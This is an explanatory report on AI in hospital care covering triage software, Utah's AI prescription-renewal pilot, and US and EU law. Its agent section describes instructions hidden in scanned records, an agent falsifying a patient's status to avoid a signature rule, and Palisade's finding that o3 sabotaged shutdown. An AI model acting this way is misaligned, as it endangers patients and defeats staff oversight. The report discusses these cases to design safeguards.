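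The software then has to match those priorities. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, from Kitware, which built some of the software, describes a version in which a language model rates how strongly each option reflects a priority. A simple formula then picks the option whose rating is closest to the medic's own rating for that priority. Suppose a thief is more badly injured than the person who tried to stop him, and the model rates treating the thief first at 0.1 for "merit" and treating the other person first at 0.9. The software would pick treating the other person first for a medic with a merit rating of 0.8, and the thief first for a medic with a rating of 0.2. *ALIGN* (2025) shows a similar real example, in which a language model chose to treat the thief first until researchers told it to value moral merit.

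People seem to trust software more when it shares their priorities, but the effect is small. In a pilot study by Smith and colleagues, 263 civilians without medical training judged AI triage decisions. When the AI agreed with their own choice, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. McVay and colleagues tested 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics, and found a correlation of 0.23 between alignment and trust when the software matched several priorities at once, so alignment explained only about 5% of the differences in trust.

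In their most striking result, participants chose the aligned software over an unaligned version in 85% of comparisons. But both options were AI, and participants had to pick one, so this doesn't show that they would hand a decision to either. The figure equals the program's target, which Kitware describes as raising the preference for aligned over baseline software from 60% to 85%. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), a later account by Kitware, describes the same target as the share of human decisions delegated to AI, which would be a much bigger achievement. Two of the researchers who presented the results with McVay work for Kitware.

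British and American researchers ran further trials in England in October 2025. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published by Dstl, the British defense laboratory involved, participants reviewed decisions by a "medic" and said whether they would delegate to it. They learned only afterwards that it was AI. Concealing this separates the effect of shared values from people's feelings about machines, but it means the trials can't show whether participants would delegate to a medic they knew was AI. Dstl was still analyzing the results in March 2026.

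A more basic problem is that trust doesn't make a decision right. Software matched to a medic who favors his own unit will favor that unit too, and the medic may trust it for that reason. Basu quotes Dominique-Jean Larrey, the French army surgeon who insisted on treating the most dangerously wounded first, "without regard to rank or distinction". A hospital that adopted this approach would also lose much of the consistency that makes delegation attractive, because a patient's place in the queue would depend on whose values the software had copied that day.

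The method could be more useful when a hospital sets its rules. Measuring how doctors rank such cases would show where they disagree, and the hospital could debate those differences openly before a crisis.

### What patients and the public accept

In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, Rolison, Gooding and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public who should rank patients for care. When 50 British adults described what good triage requires, 84% mentioned communication and 78% mentioned deep or flexible thinking, including the ability to treat cases differently. In a further study, 800 people thought staff had more understanding and emotion, and that computer programs were less biased and made fewer errors.

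Those preferences changed in later experiments, where people came to favor the program when the researchers told them it performed better, especially at avoiding bias and errors. Chiara Longoni and colleagues had earlier found that people preferred a doctor's assessment even when they knew a program was more accurate. The type of decision may explain the difference. Longoni's participants resisted mainly because they thought a program would overlook what was unusual about them, and they minded less when the decision was about an average person. Someone might therefore want a doctor to diagnose them but an impartial program to manage the queue.

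Patients facing a serious decision about their own care are more skeptical. In *Patients’ Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine*, a European survey about life-threatening heart disease, participants rejected letting algorithms decide who gets an implanted defibrillator, a device that can restart a normal heartbeat. They objected less to a risk model if they did not think of it as AI, so they may have been reacting partly to the label.

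*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites surveys in which people accept medical AI more readily when it assists professionals than when it replaces them. But on a busy ward at 3 a.m., a patient whose oxygen isn't adjusted automatically may wait ten minutes for a nurse. People who accept only assistance in a survey might answer differently if they were told about that wait.

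## How an AI agent with access to hospital systems should behave

A controller such as INTELLiVENT-ASV can change only the settings its engineers gave it, within set limits. A general-purpose AI agent, built on a language model, gets a goal in ordinary words, such as "find a bed for this patient", and decides which records to read, which systems to use and in what order. If it can perform 12 operations and a task takes eight steps, there are about 430 million possible sequences, which is too many to test, even before counting the choice of patient or the wording of each message.

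A hospital needs permission limits that hold whatever the agent decides, and rules of conduct for the choices those limits leave open. The hospital's own systems should enforce the limits. For example, an agent that manages beds might be able to read charts and message staff but have no access to drug orders or ventilators.

Limits on what the agent can do also help because it reads free text and can mistake it for a command. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, warns that a third party could mislead a model with malicious instructions hidden in a website. A letter scanned into a patient's record could also contain such instructions. If the agent can't order drugs, a hidden instruction to order one will fail even if it fools the agent.

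### Rules of conduct and the reasons for them

An agent should use only the access that the hospital meant to give it. For example, if a doctor forgets to log out, the agent should not order a scan in the doctor's name, even if the system allows it. When the agent is unsure, it should tell staff which facts conflict and how old each one is, because a confidence level such as "70%" doesn't show a nurse what to check.

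An agent should also ask staff before taking a step they can't easily undo. Asking about every step would use up the time the agent is meant to save. If it takes 300 steps a day and a nurse needs a minute to answer each question, asking about all of them would take five hours of nursing time, while asking about only the 15 riskiest would take 15 minutes.

Staff must be able to take over at any time, even if the agent disagrees. It can say so, but it may have made a mistake it can't detect, and a person who can stop it protects against that. Stopping the agent must not stop treatment, so a ventilator should keep running on its own controller, with its own fallback mode.

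Stopping an agent partway through a task can also be dangerous. Suppose an agent is moving a patient's antibiotic orders to a new ward's list, and a nurse stops it after it has canceled the old orders but before it has entered the new ones. The patient could miss a dose. Engineers can prevent this by making the two changes happen together or not at all. For other tasks, the agent should give staff a list of what it has done and what remains.

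If a rule prevents an agent from completing a task, the agent should report that it has failed. For example, a record system might require a doctor's signature for a transfer unless the patient's status is "awaiting rehabilitation". If the agent changes the status to avoid needing a signature, the transfer goes through, but the record is now false and staff don't know that anything went wrong. Failing to complete the transfer can also harm the patient, but staff can respond if the agent reports it.

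The record has to be truthful for the same reason, and it should include failed attempts. The hospital's systems should log the agent's actions independently, because a language model's account of what it did may be wrong.

Under strict rules, a patient could die while an agent waits for permission. A hospital can reduce that risk by deciding beforehand which emergency steps the agent may take alone, such as calling the resuscitation team. That seems safer than letting the agent decide during an emergency which rules still apply.

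### An agent that has to free an intensive care bed

In this invented case, a bed manager tells an agent to free an intensive care bed for a patient coming out of surgery. At 8 a.m., a doctor wrote in a note that the man in bed 7 needed 2 liters of oxygen a minute and could go to an ordinary ward. By 11 a.m., he needed 8 liters, and his breathing rate had risen from 18 to 30. The record system treats the note as approval, so it would let the agent book the transfer.

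| Situation | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| The note and the readings conflict | Check that both belong to the same patient, hold the transfer and send the doctor both sets of facts with their times | Book the transfer because the note allows it |
| The bed manager is waiting | Say that the bed is not free yet and why | List the bed as free, or say nothing |
| The bed manager says to move him anyway | Explain that a doctor has to decide, and pass the request on | Obey, or edit the note |
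| The doctor does not answer within five minutes | Call the next doctor on the list | Pick another patient and move them without approval |
| The doctor examines him and approves the transfer | Book it and record the decision | Stall because it disagrees |

The agent shouldn't assume that the newer information is right. A nurse may have entered another patient's readings by mistake, and a doctor at the bedside can check in a minute. Waiting also puts the patient coming out of surgery at risk. Under the tests in the previous section, people should weigh one patient's risk against another's, but the agent can help them decide faster by listing the other patients a doctor might consider moving.

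### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have published

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. Claude must not undermine the ability of the people legitimately responsible for it to correct it or shut it down, though it may object openly. Anthropic wants this because training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without people or the model itself detecting them.

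The constitution has a short list of absolute prohibitions, which includes attacks on critical infrastructure and critical safety systems. This would presumably cover sabotaging a hospital's ventilators, but it wouldn't settle the case of bed 7, where the danger is an honest mistake. To handle conflicts, the constitution allows the business that deploys Claude to give different users authority over different matters. If the business's own instructions conflict, Claude should generally follow the more cautious one.

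OpenAI's Model Spec says that a model should not pursue goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown. For critical systems, it mainly tells the model to limit side effects and to ask questions when an action depends on what the user meant. It gives a wrong medication dose as an example of a model that understands a task but carries it out badly.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. At the same level, a later instruction normally replaces an earlier one. If a doctor and a bed manager both count as users, the bed manager's "move him anyway" could override the doctor's earlier "keep him here". To prevent this, the hospital would have to state at the developer level that only a doctor can approve a transfer.

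Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Of the three documents, it gives the clearest guidance for an agent that could get a bed by changing a patient's status.

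Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, and it plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI already train models on their documents. Anthropic's document applies to its general-access models, so a hospital that buys a specialized model should ask what rules it was trained on. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

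### Whether models follow the rules

In 2025, Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of math problems and warned it that the computer would shut down partway through. In 79 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the shutdown to continue. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions stated that shutdown took priority over the task.

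This suggests that o3's behavior mostly reflected confusion about which instruction mattered more, rather than a drive to survive. Such confusion would still be a serious problem in a hospital, so hospitals should state the order of priority explicitly and keep a way to cut off the agent's access that doesn't depend on its cooperation. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better or fail in ways that these tests would not reveal.

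A hospital can run its own tests on copies of its records, with planted conflicts like the one in bed 7. It would need many tests, because even if an agent behaves correctly in all of 300 independent ones, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, an agent handling 200 such tasks a day would fail at two of them.

### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients at home. Its job is much narrower than a hospital agent's, but the plan is for it to make clinical decisions by itself. A renewal costs the patient $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

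The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows an AI system to renew any of 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug. The system may not start a drug or change the treatment, and the list excludes controlled substances.

To renew a prescription, the patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs, then asks the patient about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. A doctor takes over if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or other information conflicts. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can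 send it to a doctor.

Human review shrinks in three phases:

1. Doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. They check every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards.
3. They check 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. This may be because the first two thresholds apply separately to each group of medicines, as Nonalgorithmic reports. Fierce Healthcare also says the company will sample only 10% of cases in the second phase, which would be a much weaker check than the agreement requires.

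In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them, and at least one of two doctors agreed with 97%. When the AI did not recommend renewal, doctors thought it was too cautious 31% of the time. At these rates, out of 100 requests, the AI would recommend about two renewals that neither doctor would accept and send about nine requests to a doctor unnecessarily. Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more. That would save some patients a delay but could also let through more renewals that doctors would reject, which can do more harm than a delay.

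The 97% figure has two weaknesses. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. If the AI didn't know about a patient's failing kidney, the doctor reviewing its work might not know either. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* who make the same point about the system's safeguards: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

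The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that a record of dispensed drugs lacks laboratory results, blood pressure trends and notes from recent visits. It still recommends only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full records or book a free video visit. It argues that requiring one or the other would shut out some of the patients who most need easier access, and that pharmacists and telehealth doctors also often renew prescriptions with little information.

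That comparison is somewhat persuasive, but the memorandum also relies on the claim that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that needs blood tests. The memorandum itself proposes blood tests for patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. It also proposes removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list.

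Under the agreement, Doctronic must log every decision point for review, but the state waived the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. So the patient's next doctor might not know about a bad renewal, even though investigators could trace it.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. The state said "hard stops" prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. Such a limit should hold even when someone tricks the model.

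The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had not known about the agreement beforehand and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. The pilot continued, and the two sides formed a joint working group.

Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January through September 2026, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to company data that Nonalgorithmic cites. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier 72% figure unless most requests ended before the AI made a recommendation. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's results for the state.

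Officials signed the 12-month agreement in October 2025, and it allows one extension of up to a year. Nonalgorithmic described the service as still running in November 2026, so the state has either extended the agreement or is counting the 12 months from the January launch.

Utah is meanwhile expanding the approach. Three new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026). The pilots include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). The state has signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, among others (Utah News Dispatch, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026).

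The outside evaluators are an improvement. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarizes a commentary that criticized the Doctronic pilot for not planning an independent evaluation. The evaluators will learn most if they can see patients' full medical records, including later hospital visits, because those could reveal harm that the AI and the doctors reviewing its work lacked the information to predict.

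## How the law keeps people responsible

Utah set specific conditions for the AI system that renews prescriptions. General laws cover most other hospital software, and several can apply to one decision. Medical device law mainly binds the company that makes the software. Civil rights and insurance laws bind the hospitals and insurers that use it, and courts apply negligence law after a patient is harmed.

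### Four criteria for exempt decision support

In the United States, software meant to help diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, which the FDA regulates. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the exemption. Software must meet all four criteria:

1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns from a sensor.
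2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as symptoms, a test result or a treatment guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The first criterion depends partly on how often someone takes a reading. One blood pressure result is medical information, but a stream of glucose readings is a pattern. Software that checks hourly oxygen and heart rate readings for deterioration is therefore a device. The FDA accepts that there is a continuum between medical information and patterns.

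For the fourth criterion, the agency recommends that developers describe in plain language the data and tests behind the software and show when a patient's information is missing. A crisis calculator that did this would warn the triage officer when a SOFA score includes only three of its six parts.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a risk score or a single specific answer failed the third criterion. The law firm Covington points out that developers seemed to have to provide a list of options for every situation, even when only one made sense.

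The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software otherwise meets the criteria. It also dropped its blanket statement about risk scores. One of its new examples is a score that predicts future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test.

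This is weaker than an exemption because the FDA has only chosen not to enforce the rules, and it can reverse that decision. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency has not said such software meets the third criterion. The FDA also issued the new policy without first asking for public comment, which could invite a legal challenge, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

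The FDA does not extend this leniency to urgent advice. If the same heart score predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it is a device that the agency intends to oversee. The FDA argues that someone making an urgent decision has too little time to check the software's reasoning. It used to make this point under the third criterion and now makes it mainly under the fourth, with much the same result. Covington complains that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". A score that predicts deterioration over the next three days may or may not qualify.

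Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) also criticizes the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single aerospace paper from 2004. The criticism of the citation is fair, but newer evidence, such as the *JAMA* experiment described earlier, supports the concern. That experiment didn't test time pressure, though, so the FDA's claim that urgency makes the problem worse has less support.

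### A ventilator, a sepsis alert and a crisis calculator

A self-adjusting ventilator is plainly a device because it analyzes sensor readings and changes treatment without recommending anything to anyone. The FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator* also lists software that controls another medical device as a likely focus of regulation.

A sepsis alert is a device too. The FDA's guidance gives a nearly identical example: software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, from patient information and alerts a professional. In practice, though, Epic's first sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance. Another company, Prenosis, obtained authorization for its Sepsis ImmunoScore in April 2024.

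The crisis calculator is the hardest to classify. The FDA generally doesn't enforce device rules against simple calculators that clinicians use routinely, and it lists the Glasgow Coma Scale as an example. That scale is one part of SOFA, so a program that adds up SOFA points from numbers staff type in would probably be treated the same way.

Suppose the program collects new readings every hour, predicts who will die and lists the patients who should lose their ventilators. It resembles one of the FDA's examples of a regulated device, which predicts deaths in the hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care. The developer could argue that ranking patients for a scarce machine doesn't diagnose or treat any of them. The guidance has no example of a rationing score, so it's uncertain whether the FDA would regulate this program. If the FDA doesn't review simple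 calculators, it will be judging programs by how complicated their arithmetic is, even though a patient can lose a ventilator as easily through a short sum as through a neural network.

Many hospitals would also build such a tool themselves. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write separate rules for AI that academic medical centers develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues that these tools should be neither regulated like commercial devices nor left unregulated.

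### What approval, change plans and recalls can detect

Most ventilators reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Reviewers can catch a controller that performs worse than its predecessor or an alarm that users misunderstand in testing. But they usually don't see a trial of whether patients live longer, and they may miss a weakness that the older device shares.

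The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no suitable predecessor. Under it, the FDA sets requirements that later devices of the same kind must also meet, as it did with the Sepsis ImmunoScore. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which manufacturers usually run clinical trials. Even a good trial, such as ACTiVE, can miss a modest harm.

Software often changes after its release. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer make significant changes without a new application each time (McDermott+, *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*). The FDA agrees in advance to what may change and how the manufacturer will test it. The current policy is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that these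 plans are available under all three routes.

For example, a developer might get permission to retrain its sepsis alert on each hospital's records, provided the new version still finds 80% of cases in a fixed set of test patients. Extending the alert to children would need a new application. This test can stop a bad update before it reaches patients, but only if it measures the right thing. If it counts predictions made after doctors have ordered antibiotics, a version that merely copies the doctors will pass.

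Once a device is in use, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, while individual clinicians can report voluntarily. This works well when a ventilator suddenly stops but badly when a device misses a case of sepsis, because the patient seems to have died of the infection.

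Small increases in risk are even harder to see. Suppose an oxygen controller raises the risk of death from 30% to 32% in a group of 500 patients. There would be about 160 deaths instead of 150, and none of the ten extra deaths would look like a device failure. To detect the increase, someone would have to compare outcomes between groups, which incident reports are not designed to do.

A recall can then correct a fault in every hospital that has the device, often with a software update, but only after someone finds the fault. If software doesn't legally count as a device, hospitals and developers have none of these reporting duties.

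The FDA is also considering new rules for devices that use generative AI. In August, it asked for comments on a discussion paper (FDA, 2026). Under the paper's framework, the FDA would assess a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). That would bring regulation closer to the levels of automation described in the first section. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA has received more than 500 comments. Some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job (Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*).

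### How two European laws combine

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation divides devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs treatment is normally in class IIa or higher. Class III, the highest, covers devices that treat patients and largely determine the treatment from their own measurements, and its examples include closed-loop systems. A self-adjusting ventilator is therefore probably in class III in Europe, whereas most American ventilators are in the middle of three classes. An independent organization called a notified body usually has to assess a device above class I before it goes on sale in the EU.

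The AI Act adds a second set of duties. AI is "high-risk" if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs this outside assessment. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, only a narrow group of devices that manufacturers certify themselves may fall outside this category. Manufacturers can combine the paperwork for both laws. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the AI Act covers bias and training data quality more explicitly, but argues that regulators could have addressed both through guidance under the older law.

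Software can also be high-risk because of its purpose. Annex III of the AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", alongside software that ranks emergency calls. A triage program can therefore be high-risk even if it isn't a device that a notified body must assess.

The AI Act leaves a large gap because it covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written by people. INTELLiVENT-ASV may fall outside it for that reason, though device law still applies. A crisis calculator that adds up SOFA points may also fall outside it, even though its purpose is triage. Patients may therefore have less legal protection from a bad points system than from a bad machine-learning system.

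Article 14 contains the human oversight duties. Providers must design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand its limits and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output, and ignore or reverse it
- stop it in a safe state

This doesn't require a person to approve every output, so a learned oxygen controller could still act alone. For a ventilator, a "safe state" would have to mean a fallback mode that keeps the patient breathing. Under Article 26, the hospital must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Patients can ask for an explanation of some important decisions that involved an Annex III system.

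None of the high-risk duties apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) sets out the dates after amendments that took effect in July:

| Type of system | Duties begin |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, including emergency triage | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

Triage software can belong in both rows. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* notes that Annex III may include some medical devices, so a cautious developer would prepare for the earlier date. Annex III systems already on sale by that date are exempt until someone substantially modifies them, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This exemption could give a developer a legal reason not to improve an old triage tool.

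The amendments also narrowed the definition of "safety component" to exclude features that only add convenience. AI whose failure would endanger someone's health still counts.

Device makers wanted to meet the AI duties through device law alone. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe complains that industrial AI got an exemption and medical devices did not. The dispute may not be over. In December 2025 the European Commission separately proposed applying the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The July amendments also let the Commission limit AI Act duties where another law already imposes equivalent ones.

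### Section 1557 and biased tools

Most American hospitals receive federal money, so Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids them to discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. A 2024 rule applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", whether or not they are automated, so it covers a paper flowchart for rationing ventilators as well as a neural network. According to National Law Review, concern about states' crisis standards during the pandemic led to the rule.

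The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025) explains that hospitals have been barred since July 2024 from discriminating through their use of these technologies. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, age, disability or another protected trait as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The office expects more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small practice. One of its examples of possible discrimination is a crisis flowchart that screens out disabled people without an individual assessment.

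Oddly, the duty to search for bias depends on whether a score uses a protected trait as an input. The care management score described earlier disadvantaged Black patients without using race. If a similar score used no protected trait at all, the hospital would have no specific duty to look for the problem, although the general ban would still apply.

The office also counts pulse oximeters as decision tools. It suggests training staff to consider other signs of breathing trouble, to reduce the harm from oximeter errors related to skin color. This training may help a nurse, but it doesn't help an oxygen controller that reads only the oximeter.

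The rule on decision tools is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity, and Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions stand. Enforcement is less certain. The American College of Radiology noted that a reorganization and the removal of online guidance had made the government's intentions unclear. The civil rights office still acts on Section 1557. HHS (2026) reported in April that it had resolved two complaints, but both were about communication with deaf patients.

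Hospitals can't pass this duty on to the software's developer. McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* reports that the government rejected requests to share or shift liability. A hospital can therefore be responsible for bias in a product whose workings it can't inspect, so it has good reason to demand test results for each patient group before buying.

### Insurance denials that need a clinician

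Under California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care because it isn't medically necessary. That person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Insurers may use AI in the process, but the AI can't base a decision only on data about groups of patients. This restriction addresses the use of an average length of stay as a limit for everyone.

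Yet SB 1120 would probably not have helped the patients suing over nH Predict, even if they had lived in California, because federal law overrides most state rules for their Medicare Advantage plans. Separate federal rules require these plans to consider each patient's circumstances and have a suitable professional review denials of medically necessary care. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to large employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly.

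Other states have gone further in some respects. Texas bars reviewers from using an automated system to make a denial, even in part. Arizona requires the reviewing clinician to use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

All three laws still let software approve care by itself. That seems reasonable, because a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money rather than depriving a patient of treatment, as a wrong denial can.

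### Who may be liable after following or overriding software

In an American malpractice case, the main question is whether the clinician did what a reasonably competent colleague would have done. Following software's advice is not a defense by itself, and neither is ignoring it. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen wrote in *JAMA* in 2019 that a doctor who harms a patient by following advice to give an unusual drug dose may well be liable. They thought the doctor would probably not be liable for rejecting that advice and giving the standard dose, even if the software was right.

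The current legal standard of care encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, so its advice is wasted when it is better than the doctor's own judgment. The standard could shift as software improves, and failing to use AI might one day count as negligence.

Jurors may judge a doctor's response to AI advice differently from lawyers. Kevin Tobia and colleagues (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge doctors in invented cases. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors more favorably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave doctors no similar protection. A doctor who has a good reason to reject a recommendation of standard care may therefore be taking a legal risk, and could reduce it by writing the reason down. Fear of that risk could also make automation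 bias worse.

A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own, for example if it copied another hospital's alert threshold without testing it. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective design or poor warnings. Hamilton Medical's manual makes the physician responsible for removing the breathing tube, but a statement like that probably wouldn't free the company from liability for a defect in the ventilator.

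Under US Supreme Court decisions, premarket approval of a medical device blocks many state-law claims against its manufacturer, while 510(k) clearance usually doesn't. A patient may therefore find it easier to sue over a device that went through 510(k), the lighter review.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. If technical complexity makes it too hard for an injured patient to prove a defect, a court may presume one, but the patient still needs some evidence that a defect was likely. The European Commission withdrew a companion proposal on AI liability in 2025.

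### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Sanction | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | Manufacturers, and hospitals for some reports | A medical purpose, unless exempt | Warning letters, seizure, court orders | Ventilator recalls; a 2025 warning letter to WHOOP |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Mainly manufacturers | A medical purpose | Removal from sale, national penalties | Left to national authorities |
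| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and users | A regulated product or a listed use | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | None; duties start in December 2027 |
| Section 1557 rule | Federally funded health programs | Use of a decision tool in patient care | Loss of federal money, lawsuits | No widely reported case about an algorithm |
| California SB 1120 | State-regulated health insurers | A decision about medical necessity | Fines; some willful violations are crimes | No widely reported penalty |
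| Negligence and product liability | Clinicians, hospitals, manufacturers | An injury | Damages | Few rulings on medical AI |

The WHOOP case shows how quickly a regulator's priorities can change. In July 2025 the FDA told the company that its wearable blood pressure feature was an unauthorized medical device. Six months later, as Arnold & Porter point out, the agency described a very similar product as a wellness product that needs no review.

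### Whether a person's presence is enough

One way to test these laws is to imagine a reviewer who approves every output without reading it.

US device law doesn't always require a clinician to review what an AI system does. The FDA can clear a ventilator that changes the oxygen without a reviewer, which is sensible if the device is safe. The fourth criterion for exempting decision-support software is that it is meant to let a clinician check its reasoning, so the software doesn't become a device just because a clinician never checks.

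Section 1557 doesn't require a human reviewer. The civil rights office lists "human in the loop" review as one of many options for reducing discrimination. Adding a reviewer doesn't excuse a discriminatory result.

Article 14 is stricter, because oversight has to be effective and the hospital must choose people with the authority to intervene. A hospital that left its reviewers no time to check would struggle to meet that standard. But the AI Act doesn't set a minimum review time or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. The Pakistani trial of trained doctors suggests that the Act's reference to automation bias may do little by itself.

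European privacy law also restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, the restriction might still apply if a hospital employee signs each triage decision but simply follows a score, though the court has not decided a case like that.

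California's SB 1120 also requires the clinician to consider the individual patient, so a signature alone isn't enough. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the process didn't deny anyone care, because it took place after treatment. A doctor was formally responsible for every denial, so the process would have satisfied a rule that required only human sign-off. But nobody can read a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so a regulator who asked for the records would probably find that similar denials on grounds of medical necessity broke SB 1120.

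Negligence law comes closest to examining a clinician's judgment, because a court can ask what the clinician saw, knew and had time to do. But courts do this only for the few patients who sue, often years later.

Regulators could check sooner by requiring hospitals to test their reviewers on past cases and report the results. For insurers, an easy first check would be how long reviewers spend on each denial, although a slow reviewer can still approve every denial.
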